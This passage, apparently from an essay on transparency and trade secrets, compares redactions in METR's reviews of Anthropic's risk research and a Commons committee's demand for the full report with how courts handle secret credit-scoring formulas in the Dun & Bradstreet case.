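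Redactions can be lighter than this. After an exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier in the year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from cases noted in the text. The subject matter may explain part of the difference, since rivals would learn more from Anthropic's research methods than from most descriptions of risk.

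A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic for the full report on its research. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter on 4 December. White (2026) accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this a trade-off. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day. Byrne (2026) argued that a good reason not to publish the material does not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

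Byrne makes the same distinction that the Court of Justice made for credit agencies. Dun & Bradstreet has to submit its alleged secrets to the authority or court, whereas METR's agreement gives the committee no right to the evidence. Even so, CK would have to trust what a judge or expert says about a formula she may never see.

A court can make such a finding easier to trust by making it specific. A general finding that the agency complied with the law gives CK nothing to question. A more useful one would be that the expert recalculated her score from the data on file, that the result differed from the score sent to the phone company, and that her address accounted for most of the difference. She could then check the address and dispute its use without knowing the formula.

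The court could also borrow from METR's report, which includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. A similar list in a judgment would show CK which documents the expert had read, which of those CK could not see, and whether the conclusion depended on the withheld ones. If it did, her lawyer would have a strong argument for letting a second expert examine them under the same duty of secrecy.
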